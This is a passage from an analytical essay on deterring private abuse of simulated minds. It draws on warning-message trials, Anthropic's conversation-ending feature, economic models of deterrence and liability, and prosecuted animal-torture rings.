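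Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues ran this trial from November 2017 to April 2018. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022) reports the results. The software randomly assigned 419 people who tried to reach the decoy site to one of five conditions. A control group of 100 went straight to the landing page. The others first saw one of four warnings: that such material can harm the viewer, that it can harm the victims, that police can trace a computer's IP address, or that the pornography might be illegal.

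Of the people who saw no warning, 27% turned back at the landing page, compared with 38% to 52% of those shown a warning, depending on the message. Each warning group had only 65 to 99 people, so chance could account for much of the difference between messages.

The people who continued despite a warning are more relevant to deliberate abuse than those who stopped. Out of every 100 people, 73 tried to enter the site with no warning, and 48 still did after the most effective one. A single line of on-screen text therefore stopped about a third of those who would otherwise have entered, which is a very good result for such an inexpensive measure, but the other two thirds still went on. The least effective message stopped only about 15%.

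Two related trials had broadly similar results. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to enter a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to continue. CrimeSolutions reports 43% for one of the groups that saw a message about the law. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, a trial with 474 young men, three quarters of the control group tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47% of those who saw a warning. Some of these warnings threatened consequences and others offered help. At best, a warning stopped slightly more than half of the men who would otherwise have gone on.

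The trials measured clicks, so they provide little evidence about motives. Some people who turned back may have gone to another site, and some who continued may have been merely curious. At least one of the warnings also relied on the fear of getting caught, and a message about tracing IP addresses would not worry someone whose computer is offline.

A much larger project dealt with people searching for child abuse material itself. In March 2022 Pornhub introduced a chatbot called reThink on its British website. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images online, the site's owner keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. Anyone who uses one sees a warning that the search is illegal, and the chatbot offers to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential service that helps people change their behaviour.

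*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the period up to August 2023. The chatbot appeared 2.8 million times in that period and led to 1,656 requests for more information, about six for every 10,000 appearances, and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. *reThink Chatbot*, a set of slides about the project by Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, adds that 46 people who contacted the helpline had evidently come across the chatbot. If the aim was to get people into treatment, very few took up the offer, though it is worth something that a few dozen people asked for help with such a problem.

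The chatbot and warning seem to have done more to interrupt searches. The evaluation found that the total number of searches for child abuse material on Pornhub fell, and the Internet Watch Foundation reports that most sessions in which the warning appeared showed no sign of a second such search. The total was still large. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports 4,400,960 warnings over the whole trial, a number Scanlan called "quite scary high". But the website is very popular, and according to the slides more than 99.8% of sessions contained no search that triggered the warning.

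The people who stopped may not have changed their minds. The evaluators observed traffic on a live website and did not randomly assign which searchers saw a warning, so other causes may have contributed to the fall. Pornhub had banned the search terms, so trying again there was unlikely to turn up much. Because the evaluators tracked sessions rather than people, they also could not distinguish someone who went to a less scrupulous site from someone who had decided to stop.

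These results are probably too encouraging as an analogy for simulated minds. A searcher sees the warning a few seconds after typing a query, while he is still acting on impulse. An abuser with a mind file has already taken many deliberate steps and could have turned back at any of them. The searcher also cannot remove the warning, because the website belongs to someone else.

### A setting that lets an AI system leave

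The AI company Anthropic has built a protective setting into two of its models in case they have interests of their own. On 15 August 2025 it announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat services. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reserves this for rare and extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. Anthropic said it developed the feature mainly as part of exploratory work on the welfare of AI systems, and that it was highly uncertain about their moral status.

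The feature resembles the proposal that a simulated mind should be able to pause itself, but it does not make abuse much harder. According to the trade news site Storyboard18, a user whose conversation Claude has ended can immediately start another or edit and resend the last message, so someone set on being abusive loses only a few seconds. Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment and said it would keep refining it. Even in this form, it may discourage people who are only venting.

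The power to leave would have a similar weakness for a simulated human mind, because the operator could restart the mind from its file. To protect such minds properly, a default would also have to limit restarts. A hosted service can keep such a default in place because its users never control the software, but the owner of a private copy may remove it.

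## Why liability and punishment depend on getting caught

Someone who tortures a simulated mind at home may have removed every safeguard and kept his friends from finding out. A court could still make him pay damages or send him to prison, but only after somebody discovers what he did and connects it to him. How much these penalties deter him therefore depends on how likely he thinks he is to get caught.

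### The expected cost of an offence

Economists usually analyse this with a model from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), in which a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

In the simplest model, which assumes that courts convict everyone who gets caught, an abuser offends when b > p × S, where b is the benefit to him, p is the probability of detection and S is the sanction. The legal economist Steven Shavell calls p × S the expected sanction. He explains in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) that the rule fits people who are neutral about risk. For them, a 50% chance of two years in prison is exactly as bad as one year for certain.

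Suppose an abuser has a 1% chance of getting caught for torturing a simulated mind for an evening, and the sentence is ten years. The expected punishment is about five weeks in prison, which would deter most people. But the chance of getting caught may be far lower if the computer is in a locked room with no network connection. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected punishment falls to about nine hours.

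Deterrence also depends on whether each evening of abuse brings a new risk of detection. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that if each offence has a chance p of being detected, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% an evening, that comes to 63% after 100 evenings. The formula suits a burglar, who may run into a new witness at every house. The man in the spare room meets no witnesses, so another evening adds little to his risk. His risk comes mostly from what he buys, what he says and whom he shows. If he has a 1% chance of ever getting caught and abuses minds on 300 evenings, the expected five weeks of punishment are spread over all of them, at about three hours an evening.

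### Why longer sentences soon stop helping

If offenders are unlikely to be caught, the state could try to compensate with longer sentences. Shavell's rule is to take the sentence that would be right if punishment were certain and divide it by the chance of imposing it. A two-year sentence would become six years if only one in three offenders were caught, and 200 years if only one in a hundred were. Shavell notes that a state cannot impose even 100 years.

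As long as the sentence fits within a human lifetime, accepting a lower chance of capture in return for a longer sentence looks attractive because police cost money. A 40% chance of five years in prison and a 10% chance of twenty both come to two expected years, but the second needs much less police work. Becker suggests this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them.

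Longer sentences make up less well for a low chance of detection if the later years deter less than the first. Shavell gives several reasons why they might. Prisoners get used to prison, people care less about the distant future, and much of the disgrace comes from having gone to prison at all. Suppose each year troubles the abuser 10% less than the year before. A ten-year sentence is then as bad for him as 6.5 years would be if every year were as bad as the first. A twenty-year sentence is as bad as 8.8 such years, and an endless sentence is as bad as ten. At a 1% chance of detection, the expected punishment from even an endless sentence would again be about five weeks.

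Becker shows that people who prefer risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment. He also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, in which case raising the punishment would make it less likely to be imposed.

Shavell observes that when someone's aim is to do harm, he benefits more from greater harm and so becomes harder to deter. Unlike a typical thief, a sadist benefits from his victim's distress, so he may be willing to risk the most to commit the abuse that most needs preventing.

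### People who cannot pay

Liability has a lower maximum penalty than prison because it can take only what a person owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who cannot pay the full amount that a court awards against them. Suppose an abuser owns €50,000 and a court orders him to pay €1,000,000. He loses only €50,000. If the probability of detection is 1%, his expected cost is €500, rather than the €10,000 it would be if he could pay in full. Raising the damages to €10 million would leave it at €500, and someone who owned nothing would face no expected cost.

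Liability can still work well on careless operators. Shavell compares strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, where they pay only if they took too little care. Taking care only makes payment less likely under strict liability, but it rules out payment under negligence, so even people who own less than the harm they might cause can have good reason to take proper care. If leaving a distress alarm on inconveniences the operator by the equivalent of €100 and saves him an expected €500, he will leave it on. A deliberate abuser has to give up something worth much more than €100 to him, because taking proper care means stopping the abuse he wants to commit.

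Companies can be judgment-proof too. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm with $100,000 in assets could spend $10,000 to prevent pollution that would do $25,000 of harm. The authorities have only a 5% chance of tracing the pollution to the firm, so it can expect to lose at most $5,000 by polluting, which is less than prevention would cost. Only a penalty above $200,000, twice what the firm owns, would deter it. A small company that could relieve its simulated workers' distress for $10,000 would make the same calculation, even though it bears them no ill will.

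Drivers have a similar problem, and many governments solve it by making them buy insurance. People who own little have a weak motive to buy it voluntarily. For example, Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go towards damages they couldn't pay anyway.

Compulsory insurance would not solve deliberate abuse. Insurers typically exclude intentional wrongs, and Shavell notes that the law may treat insurance as void if it covers conduct contrary to public policy. Otherwise an abuser could torture minds and have his insurer pay the damages. But the exclusion means the victim's side can collect only from the abuser, and a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to take a case worth at most €50,000.

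### A victim who cannot sue

A simulated mind may have no legal right to sue. Even if it has one, it cannot leave the computer to find a lawyer. A guardian or the person whose leaked brain scan was used to make it could sue instead, but only after finding out that the copy exists.

The evidence is also unusually easy to destroy. The victim of an ordinary assault has bruises and can describe what happened. An abuser who deletes a running copy destroys both the injuries and the only witness, because the mind file the copy was started from holds no memory of the abuse. Even if a court later ordered him to pay damages, the mind that suffered would no longer exist to benefit.

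A legislature could reduce the need for evidence of abuse by banning the possession of mind files without permission. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the file was on the defendant's computer, not that he had used it to hurt anybody. This would make conviction much easier once the police had seized the computer, but they would still need a reason to seize it.

### Why the law uses prison as well as damages

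Prison can deter some people whom damages and fines cannot. Shavell (1985) argues in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that prison is needed when the fine required to deter someone is more than he owns. That fine rises as his chance of getting caught falls. Suppose an evening of abuse is worth €2,000 to a man who owns €50,000 and has a 1% chance of getting caught. Only a fine above €200,000 would deter him. With a ten-year sentence, the same 1% chance would mean an average of about five weeks in prison. He might well pay more than €2,000 to avoid five weeks in prison, in which case the ten-year sentence would deter him.

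Shavell recommends prison only where fines fail to deter, because fines just transfer money, whereas prisons are costly to run and make people suffer. Some people will offend even when the sentence is as heavy as it can be. Punishing them adds suffering without deterring them, but in practice courts can't tell who they are. In one of Shavell's examples, the heaviest possible sanction equals a loss of 50 units to the offender, and one group would gain 40 from the offence while another would gain 70. A sanction of 40 deters the first group, but the second offends anyway and is punished. If the first group is large enough, it is still worth punishing everyone who gets caught.

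This reasoning leaves out that prisoners cannot easily go on offending. Even if the threat of prison did not deter a sadist, locking him up would protect the minds he might have abused during his sentence, though that protection also begins only when he gets caught.

### What studies of punishment have found

Criminologists have tried to measure whether people respond more to the chance of getting caught or to the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes that the chance of getting caught matters more. In *Deterrence*, he specifies that he means the chance of apprehension, not what happens to the offender afterwards.

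The early studies, from the 1960s and 1970s, compared American states. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, report that these studies consistently found less crime where a larger share of crimes led to prison, but generally found no such link with time served. The studies have serious faults as evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime. Crime may affect punishment as well as punishment affecting crime. Researchers also used the number of recorded crimes to calculate both the crime rate and the chance of prison. If a state overcounted its crimes, its crime rate looked too high and its chance of prison too low, so counting errors alone could produce the link between more prison and less crime.

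Studies from the 1990s followed states over time and compared crime with the number of people in prison. The estimates ranged from no effect to a 0.4% fall in crime for each 1% rise in imprisonment. Durlauf and Nagin do not think these studies reveal much about deterrence. Crime can fall simply because more people are locked up, and the number of prisoners doesn't show whether more offenders were going to prison or the same number were staying longer.

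Nagin finds five later studies of prison more convincing, and they do not all agree:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent prison made people much more likely to pay overdue fines, even though the prison terms were short.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one.
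- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Offending in Florida showed no clear drop at 18, when people start to face adult courts and heavier penalties.
- In a national survey, young men who reached that age thought they were about 5 percentage points more likely to go to jail for car theft, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

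Nagin infers that the first part of a prison sentence deters most and that making a long sentence longer adds little. If so, a new law against torturing simulated minds might deter some abusers by threatening a year or two in prison where there had been no penalty, while raising a sentence from ten years to twenty might deter far fewer. *Five Things About Deterrence*, a 2016 summary by the US National Institute of Justice, points out that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, which is another reason not to expect much from harsher sentences.

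The evidence on police is more encouraging. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies consistently find less crime where there are more police. Some of these studies use sudden changes in policing, such as those during terror alerts, which helps rule out the possibility that changes in crime caused the changes in policing. Durlauf and Nagin call their conclusions tentative, but suggest that moving money from prisons to police could reduce crime.

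Street patrols have no obvious equivalent for private computers. Poisoning is a closer comparison, because poisoners also work out of sight and hope that nobody will recognise the crime. Shavell cites research linking advances in toxicology to a fall in poisonings, which gives some reason to think that secret offenders respond to better detection. Inspection of private computers would be meant to deter abuse in the same way, by raising the probability of getting caught.

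Nagin also mentions losses beyond the sentence itself, of friends, family, work and standing, which may hurt more than the sentence and may begin with the arrest. The man in the spare room would presumably dread his neighbours finding out, so the norm against abuse could deter him through the fear of arrest even though it does not influence him in private. But the deterrent effect of this fear, like that of a prison sentence, depends on p.

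### Who responds to the threat

Deterrence research often divides people into those who obey the law whatever the penalty, those who obey it because of the penalty, and those who break it regardless. Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, sorted 412 university students into these groups by asking them to imagine that they had been drinking and had to decide whether to drive home. He classed 21% as "acute conformists", who would obey anyway, and 62% as deterrable. The US Justice Department's abstract gives 8% for the third group, the "incorrigible", and 38% for the students who did not respond to the threat of punishment. Subtracting the 21% who conformed from that 38% leaves 17%, so the 8% is probably an error. Students in the incorrigible group were the most likely to have driven drunk before.

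We cannot use these percentages to estimate how many people would torture simulated minds, because drink-driving tempts ordinary people who want to get home, while few people have any wish to torture. The conformists would presumably be a much larger share, and most of the rest might just be careless. But the threat of punishment still matters only to the middle group, so a law can look very successful across the whole population while doing nothing about the people it was mainly meant for.

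Which group a person falls into also depends on the crime. In *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018) gave 428 convicted felons scenarios about drunk driving, assault and robbery, and found that the same person often fell into different groups for different crimes. Someone might therefore be incorrigible about drunk driving but quite easy to deter from torturing a simulated mind.

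In Becker's terms, the size of the third group depends on p, the probability of detection. A ten-year sentence amounts to an expected five weeks in prison if p is 1%, and five years if p is 50%. Someone might risk five weeks but not five years, so he would look incorrigible at the lower probability and deterrable at the higher one. A few people would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught, and others might act on impulse without considering the risk. An ideological abuser might even want a trial because it would give him an audience. But if detection is rare, the group that still offends also includes people whom nobody has seriously tried to deter.

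Experience can also leave people's sense of risk unchanged. In *On Deterrence*, Schubert and Mulvey discuss a group of young, heavy offenders whose perceived risk stayed flat over time. They suggest it may already have been as low as it could go, and that some people may never perceive enough risk to stop. Someone who has abused simulated minds in private for years without consequences has good reason to feel just as safe.

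### Why not every offence can carry the maximum

If every deliberate abuse of a simulated mind carried the maximum sentence, to make up for the low chance of getting caught, the law would give abusers no reason to choose a lesser abuse over a worse one. Stigler pointed out that if the law executes people for minor assaults as well as for murders, someone who has committed an assault faces no further punishment for committing murder, and that a thief who loses his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser crime marginal deterrence.

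Crimes against simulated minds could vary enormously in scale. Suppose a man gets twenty years for hurting one mind for an evening. He then has no legal reason to stop at one copy or one evening. He may even have a reason to delete the mind, because deletion adds no penalty and makes him less likely to get caught. To discourage the worst abuse, the law has to reserve its longest sentences for it. It might give two years for one copy and twenty for a hundred, and reduce the sentence of anyone who kept the mind safe and handed it over.

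However, this weakens the threat against the lesser offence. At a detection probability of 1%, a two-year sentence amounts to an expected sentence of about one week. Raising it to twenty years for an offence that makes a hundred times as many minds suffer adds only about nine weeks. A legislature has to divide the available years of prison between deterring people from starting and deterring them from going further, and when detection is unlikely, both deterrents are weak.

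The problem is less severe for ordinary crimes. Police look harder for people who commit worse ones, so, as Stigler notes, the chance of being caught tends to rise with the seriousness of the crime. But this happens because someone reports the murder or the large theft. A hundred tortured copies in a locked room may attract no more attention than one, unless the extra hardware or electricity use reveals them.

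### Making suppliers careful

A deliberate abuser usually needs things from other people, such as a mind file, a computer or a hosting service. The law could put pressure on these suppliers even if it can't put much on the abuser. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Companies that host simulated minds and clinics that make brain scans are in a similar position.

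Shavell lists this kind of liability among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. It works if the third party has money to lose and some control over what the wrongdoer does. A hosting company with €200 million can pay a €1 million judgment in full. If only one case in a hundred were discovered, a court could multiply the damages by a hundred and the company could still pay. Its expected cost would then be €1 million per case, compared with €500 for the man who owns €50,000, which would give the company a financial reason to investigate suspicious customers.

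The law can also penalise a supplier for being careless, whether or not anyone finds a tortured mind. Shavell calls this act-based liability. If an act has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, the person pays $100 for the act itself. For mind files, this would mean fining a seller who didn't ask for proof of consent, or a clinic that stored scans insecurely. An auditor could find such carelessness in the company's own records, without looking at anyone's private computer, so the chance of detecting it could be high even where the chance of detecting the abuse is tiny.

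Gatekeepers would be particularly useful against operators who abuse minds for money. Someone who sells torture has to advertise to strangers, any of whom might be a police officer, and needs a way to take payment. If payment companies were liable for helping him, they would have a reason to cut him off, and without the income he would lose his motive to continue.

But a supplier that fears large damages may refuse harmless customers or start searching everybody's data. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how governments already require firms to write contracts that let them inspect the businesses they deal with and punish those that break the rules. He warns that a badly designed system of this kind gives firms broad authority without accountability. A hosting company that scanned every customer's simulated minds for signs of distress would be doing this kind of inspection, and its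 customers might have less protection if it misused that power than if a government did.

### Theft, free copies and home-made minds

The man in the spare room got his file through a leak from medical research, so he never dealt with a seller. Liability could have made the leak less likely. A clinic that expected to pay for leaks might keep scans on machines that never release a copy, or put a hidden mark in every copy so investigators could trace a leak to its source. But a small clinic might also be judgment-proof. The state could refuse to license clinics with too few assets, but Shavell points out that such rules also shut out careful people with little money.

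Careful sellers can do much less to stop abusers once a mind file leaks. A buyer who is refused a rare poison has to find another dealer with some in stock, but a mind file can be copied without limit, so one person who gives it away can supply everyone. Even if 99 sellers check their customers, an abuser can get the file from one anonymous user who posts it online. That user has no business to lose and may have no money, and the police have to find him first, so the threat of liability deters him about as little as it deters the abuser.

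Control over mind files therefore protects people most before the first leak. A person whose scan has never left a secure host may be fairly safe, but someone whose file is already circulating cannot retrieve it, even if the courts punish many sellers.

An operator who makes a simulated mind himself doesn't need a file from anyone else. He might scan his dog, or build an artificial mind from published research if that ever becomes possible. Only his hardware supplier would then be in a position to stop him. If running a mind took a data centre, the supplier would have few customers and could ask each of them what the equipment was for. If an ordinary home computer were enough, the supplier couldn't tell an abuser from someone who edits films. Making the supplier liable would either raise the price of every computer to cover abuse it couldn't prevent, or push it to build in a way of checking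 what its customers run.

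## Private animal cruelty and how it comes to light

People who are cruel to animals at home are probably the closest existing parallel to deliberate abusers of simulated minds. The animal can suffer but cannot report it, and the abuser controls the place where he keeps it. This cruelty is illegal in Britain and the United States, so official records there give some idea of how often abusers get caught.

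### How much cruelty reaches the police

In 2001 and 2002, interviewers asked 43,093 American adults about their mental health and behaviour, including cruelty to animals. According to *Correlates of cruelty to animals in the United States* (2009), 1.8% had ever been cruel to an animal. The country had more than 200 million adults at the time, so this rate suggests that at least 3.6 million of them had been.

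The true number could be higher, because some people won't admit cruelty to an interviewer. Addington and Randour point out in *Intentional Cruelty vs Neglect* that the survey's measure combined deliberate abuse with neglect, so the number of deliberate abusers could also be lower. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites research in which 55% of college students said they had intentionally harmed or killed at least one animal. That is about thirty times the survey's figure, presumably because the two studies counted quite different acts.

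American police forces began sending reports of animal cruelty to the FBI's national database only in 2016. Addington and Randour counted 8,740 incidents for 2017 and 2018 combined, from forces that covered roughly 36% of the population. If the other forces recorded cruelty at the same rate, the national total would be about 12,000 incidents a year, or just under half a million in 40 years. Even if each incident involved a different person, that is only about one in seven of the 3.6 million.

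This calculation is very rough and probably makes the police look worse than they are, because many forces were new to recording the offence. Delaware, one of the smallest states, reported more cases than any other. Addington and Randour think the likely reason is that only Delaware had a statewide animal welfare office.

In Britain, too, far more people complain about cruelty than are convicted of it. The RSPCA is a charity that investigates cruelty in England and Wales and brings its own prosecutions. Its hotline received more than a million calls a year between 2016 and 2021, according to the UK Centre for Animal Law's report *Animal Welfare in the UK* (2024). In 2018 the RSPCA secured convictions against 747 people, 66 of whom went to prison, according to its *Prosecutions Annual Report 2018*.

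Including cases brought by other prosecutors, prosecutions for offences involving animals in England and Wales averaged 3,214 a year between 2016 and 2022, and 63% ended in conviction. A-LAW warns that the Ministry of Justice has since revised its data and that the new figures differ significantly. In Northern Ireland, less than 2% of calls to the police about animal welfare or cruelty led to a conviction. Scotland publishes no comparable figures.

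These numbers make it likely that most cruelty goes unpunished, but they do not give the probability of catching someone who deliberately tortures an animal. Many complaints concern neglect, and some are mistaken. Officials also settle many cases without going to court. In Northern Irish councils' records of how they handled complaints about pets and other non-farmed animals, the owner voluntarily gave up the animal in 32% of cases, and the council saw no need for further action in another 30%. The American survey may count someone who kicked a dog once, thirty years ago. A determined abuser who lies to interviewers and is never reported would be missing from both the survey and the police records.

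Addington and Randour found that 35% of intentional cruelty incidents reported to police ended in an arrest, compared with 26% of neglect cases. An abuser's overall risk of arrest is that 35% multiplied by the chance that someone reports him, but nobody knows how likely a report is.

### How cases begin

No authority in Britain routinely inspects homes for cruelty to pets, so a pet's protection depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong and reporting it. Officials do inspect licensed premises such as zoos, boarding kennels and riding schools every one to three years, according to the Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the British government. The committee rates the public's chances of noticing a problem as variable for pets and very low for farm animals that live indoors.

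Neighbours may hear an animal crying or see that it is starving, a vet may suspect that an injury doesn't fit the owner's story, or a passer-by may find the body. In May 2025 two kittens were found hanging from a tree in a park in Ruislip, north-west London, with knives, blowtorches and scissors nearby. A girl of 16 and a boy of 17 confessed and received sentences of nine and twelve months. The case prompted a BBC investigation, which the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense published in Portuguese.

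Police also discover cruelty while investigating something else. About 20% of the intentional cruelty incidents that Addington and Randour studied happened alongside another crime, most often a violent one, compared with only 3% of neglect incidents. In one Welsh case, police raided a woman's house in 2019 for reasons unrelated to animals and seized her phone. They found 22 videos of her mistreating her pet marmoset, including one of her flushing it down a toilet, according to Washington Newsday's *Woman Tortures Exotic Monkey in a Sadistic Way*, which relies on British newspapers. The police would probably never have known about the abuse if she had not filmed it.

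Other abusers publish the evidence themselves. A Minnesota man filmed himself injuring animals and posted the videos online, some for free and others for up to $99.99. He earned at least $1,500 from them, according to CBS News' *Minnesota man who sold animal torture videos online convicted in federal court*. The court convicted him on 16 counts, each carrying up to seven years in prison.

### The monkey-torture groups

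The best-documented recent cases involve online groups whose members paid people, mostly in Indonesia, to torture monkeys on camera. Many of the members were sadistic in the sense used earlier, since they paid for real suffering and enjoyed watching it. The torturers may have been mainly instrumental abusers. A senior British wildlife crime officer said £200 could be a month's wages for some of them.

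Two of the members, Holly LeGresley and Adriana Orme, lived in Worcestershire. According to Luck's *Two women jailed after being part of 'sickening and sadistic' monkey torture*, they discovered the "monkey hate" community during the Covid-19 pandemic, first through YouTube and then in private groups on Telegram and Discord. LeGresley welcomed new members, kept an archive of thousands of images and videos, and ran a poll on which torture the group should pay for next. An American organiser known as the Torture King was their link to Indonesia. In 2024 a British court jailed LeGresley for two years and Orme for 15 months, and an American court gave the organiser three years and four months.

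The arrests followed a year-long BBC investigation, and the campaign group Action for Primates supplied evidence to the police, according to The Independent's *Women jailed for roles in ‘sickening and wicked’ global monkey torture ring*. The judge described both women as being of good character, so checks on people with criminal records would not have found them.

Peter Stanley, from Liverpool, was jailed for 20 months for posting three monkey torture videos in a private Facebook group. He told police that the group required new members to post three videos to show they would not report the others. The rule may have reassured the group, but it also made each member commit an offence in front of witnesses. The Independent's *Man jailed for posting monkey torture videos on Facebook site* reports that an animal welfare group spotted his posts and gave police his user ID, and that detectives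 then found 75 torture videos on his phone. He had also searched online for how to tell if a baby monkey is distressed, which fits the earlier point that sadists want to be certain their victims suffer.

The ringleader of another set of closed groups, Bartosz Poklek, aged 30, took much more care. He ran them from a rented room in a shared house in south-east London. Members pooled their money, usually a few hundred each, and Poklek found people abroad to catch and torture macaques. He messaged strangers offering cash and approached legitimate pet shops. According to LBC's *UK-based ringleader behind monkey torture network jailed for just 39 months*, police compared the security in his room to a James Bond film. Software on his computer could have wiped the evidence if anyone interfered with it, so police called in a digital forensics expert. More than 10,500 files were recovered, almost 3,000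 of which showed people torturing and killing baby monkeys.

Poklek's housemates were shocked when they found out. They had suspected nothing, because the monkeys were in Indonesia and he had only a computer in his room. In that respect he is the closest known parallel to the man in the spare room. But he needed paying members, torturers and suppliers, and any of them could have exposed him.

Poklek pleaded guilty to encouraging or assisting an offence, publishing obscene material for gain and possessing indecent images of children. In October 2026 the judge sentenced him to three years and three months, and said the maximum for such cruelty was "too low by a significant margin". Because he had already spent a year in custody, he became eligible for release within weeks. The authorities then held him for deportation to Poland, as LBC reported in *Ringleader of global 'zoosadism' monkey torture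 network freed weeks after sentencing*. A five-year court order restricts his internet use and financial transactions.

The court heard that other offenders in Poklek's group were interested in child abuse and believed that paying for monkey torture kept them from committing worse crimes. People who tortured simulated minds might well use the same excuse. Poklek's case does not support it, since he paid for monkey torture and also had indecent images of children.

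American prosecutors have pursued similar groups. On 23 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced that four people from Arizona, Connecticut and North Carolina had pleaded guilty to conspiring to create and distribute torture videos. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona man pleads guilty for his involvement in 'animal crush' videos* (2026), they met on Telegram to discuss what they wanted to see and sent money to Indonesia through payment apps. A court had already given an Ohio man, whom the authorities call one of the sources of the videos, nine years in prison.

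Davis (2026) explains in *4 People Involved in Online Monkey Torture Ring Plead Guilty* that the four were among 11 people indicted together in 2025. The campaign group Lady Freethinker, citing the Department of Justice, says the 11 allegedly paid for 79 acts of abuse and that a child in Indonesia carried them out.

Another American ring had a similar structure. Amanda Fourez, from Illinois, paid thousands of dollars for videos made to her specifications and controlled who received them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Woman Pleads Guilty to Distributing and Conspiring to Create and Distribute*. IBTimes UK's *Amanda Leigh Fourez Pleads Guilty to Commissioning the Graphic Genital Mutilation* (2026) reports that Fourez made at least 11 payments and that a woman in Tennessee sent written instructions for the torture she wanted. The woman in Tennessee was sentenced to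 40 months and Fourez to 31, according to Legal Reader's *Illinois Woman Sentenced in Monkey Abuse Video Case*.

In December 2026 a federal judge in Georgia sentenced Victoria Boyter, aged 49, to 15 months for distributing monkey-torture videos. She admitted helping to run groups on five platforms. CBS News' *Georgia woman acted as administrator in online monkey torture chat groups* reports that she distributed videos from June 2022 to November 2024. She continued for more than two years even though she was showing illegal material to groups of strangers, so someone who showed it to nobody could presumably continue for much longer.

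### The cat-torture groups

In 2025 the BBC and CNN both investigated groups that torture cats. Many of these groups began in China, which has no law against cruelty to pets, but their members now live in many countries. *The secret war between cat lovers and the abusers who profit* (Wright, Watson and colleagues, CNN) describes a market in which producers advertise a particular cat and buyers choose how it will die. Ordinary videos cost up to $50, and custom videos often cost more than $1,300. Some members also want fame, and activists say the best-known torturers are treated like celebrities.

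Most figures on the size of these groups come from Feline Guardians, an activist group that monitors them and campaigns for tougher action. It counted a new torture video every 14 hours on average between May 2023 and May 2024, in 24 active groups, the largest with more than a thousand members. By early 2025 it was counting one about every two and a half hours in the Chinese Telegram groups it followed, mostly from abusers it had not seen before. Some of the increase could be because the activists found more groups, although they also had reason to think that the abuse itself was spreading.

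Volunteers from Feline Guardians pretend to be buyers and befriend the torturers. They study the background of each video for clues to where it was filmed, look for names in bank details, and interview neighbours. One volunteer in China, who uses the name Chen, says he has exposed more than a dozen people. But the innermost groups admit only those who film themselves torturing a cat to death, which volunteers will not do.

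Infiltrators can also identify the wrong person. One activist spent weeks befriending the user of an account called Little Winnie and persuaded him to make a video call. From the call, the group identified a 27-year-old man in Tokyo, who told the BBC he had nothing to do with it.

These cases also somewhat support the worry that publicity attracts new abusers. One Chinese buyer told CNN that he first watched such videos as a teenager, after seeing a news report about them. The BBC found that a man gained a cult following and imitators after Chinese authorities detained him for 15 days over two extremely graphic videos. Neither example shows that silence would have been better, since news reports also brought in the volunteers and put pressure on the police.

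The buyer said he would never hurt an animal himself and keeps rescued cats and dogs. His wife knows nothing about the videos. If he is telling the truth, he is a vicarious sadist who depends on someone else to do the torturing. With a simulated mind, he might not feel that he was hurting anyone "himself" if he only had to choose an option from a menu.

### What the law forbids

In 1999 the United States made it a crime to sell recordings of illegal cruelty to animals. Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one, ruling that it violated the right to free speech because it was broad enough to cover ordinary hunting videos. Later that year Congress passed a narrower law, the Animal Crush Video Prohibition Act, which covers obscene videos of people crushing, burning,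 drowning or otherwise seriously injuring animals.

The Preventing Animal Cruelty and Torture Act of 2019 (PACT Act) made the cruelty itself a federal crime even if nobody films it, but only where it has some federal connection, such as trade between states. Creating or distributing videos of it can bring up to seven years in prison. The federal statute doesn't punish possessing them, so someone who keeps a private collection is much less exposed to federal prosecution than someone who shares one.

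In England and Wales, the maximum sentence for causing an animal unnecessary suffering rose from six months to five years on 29 June 2021, according to the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges. The case against LeGresley and Orme was the first in which British prosecutors used the Serious Crime Act 2007 to prosecute people for paying for cruelty abroad.

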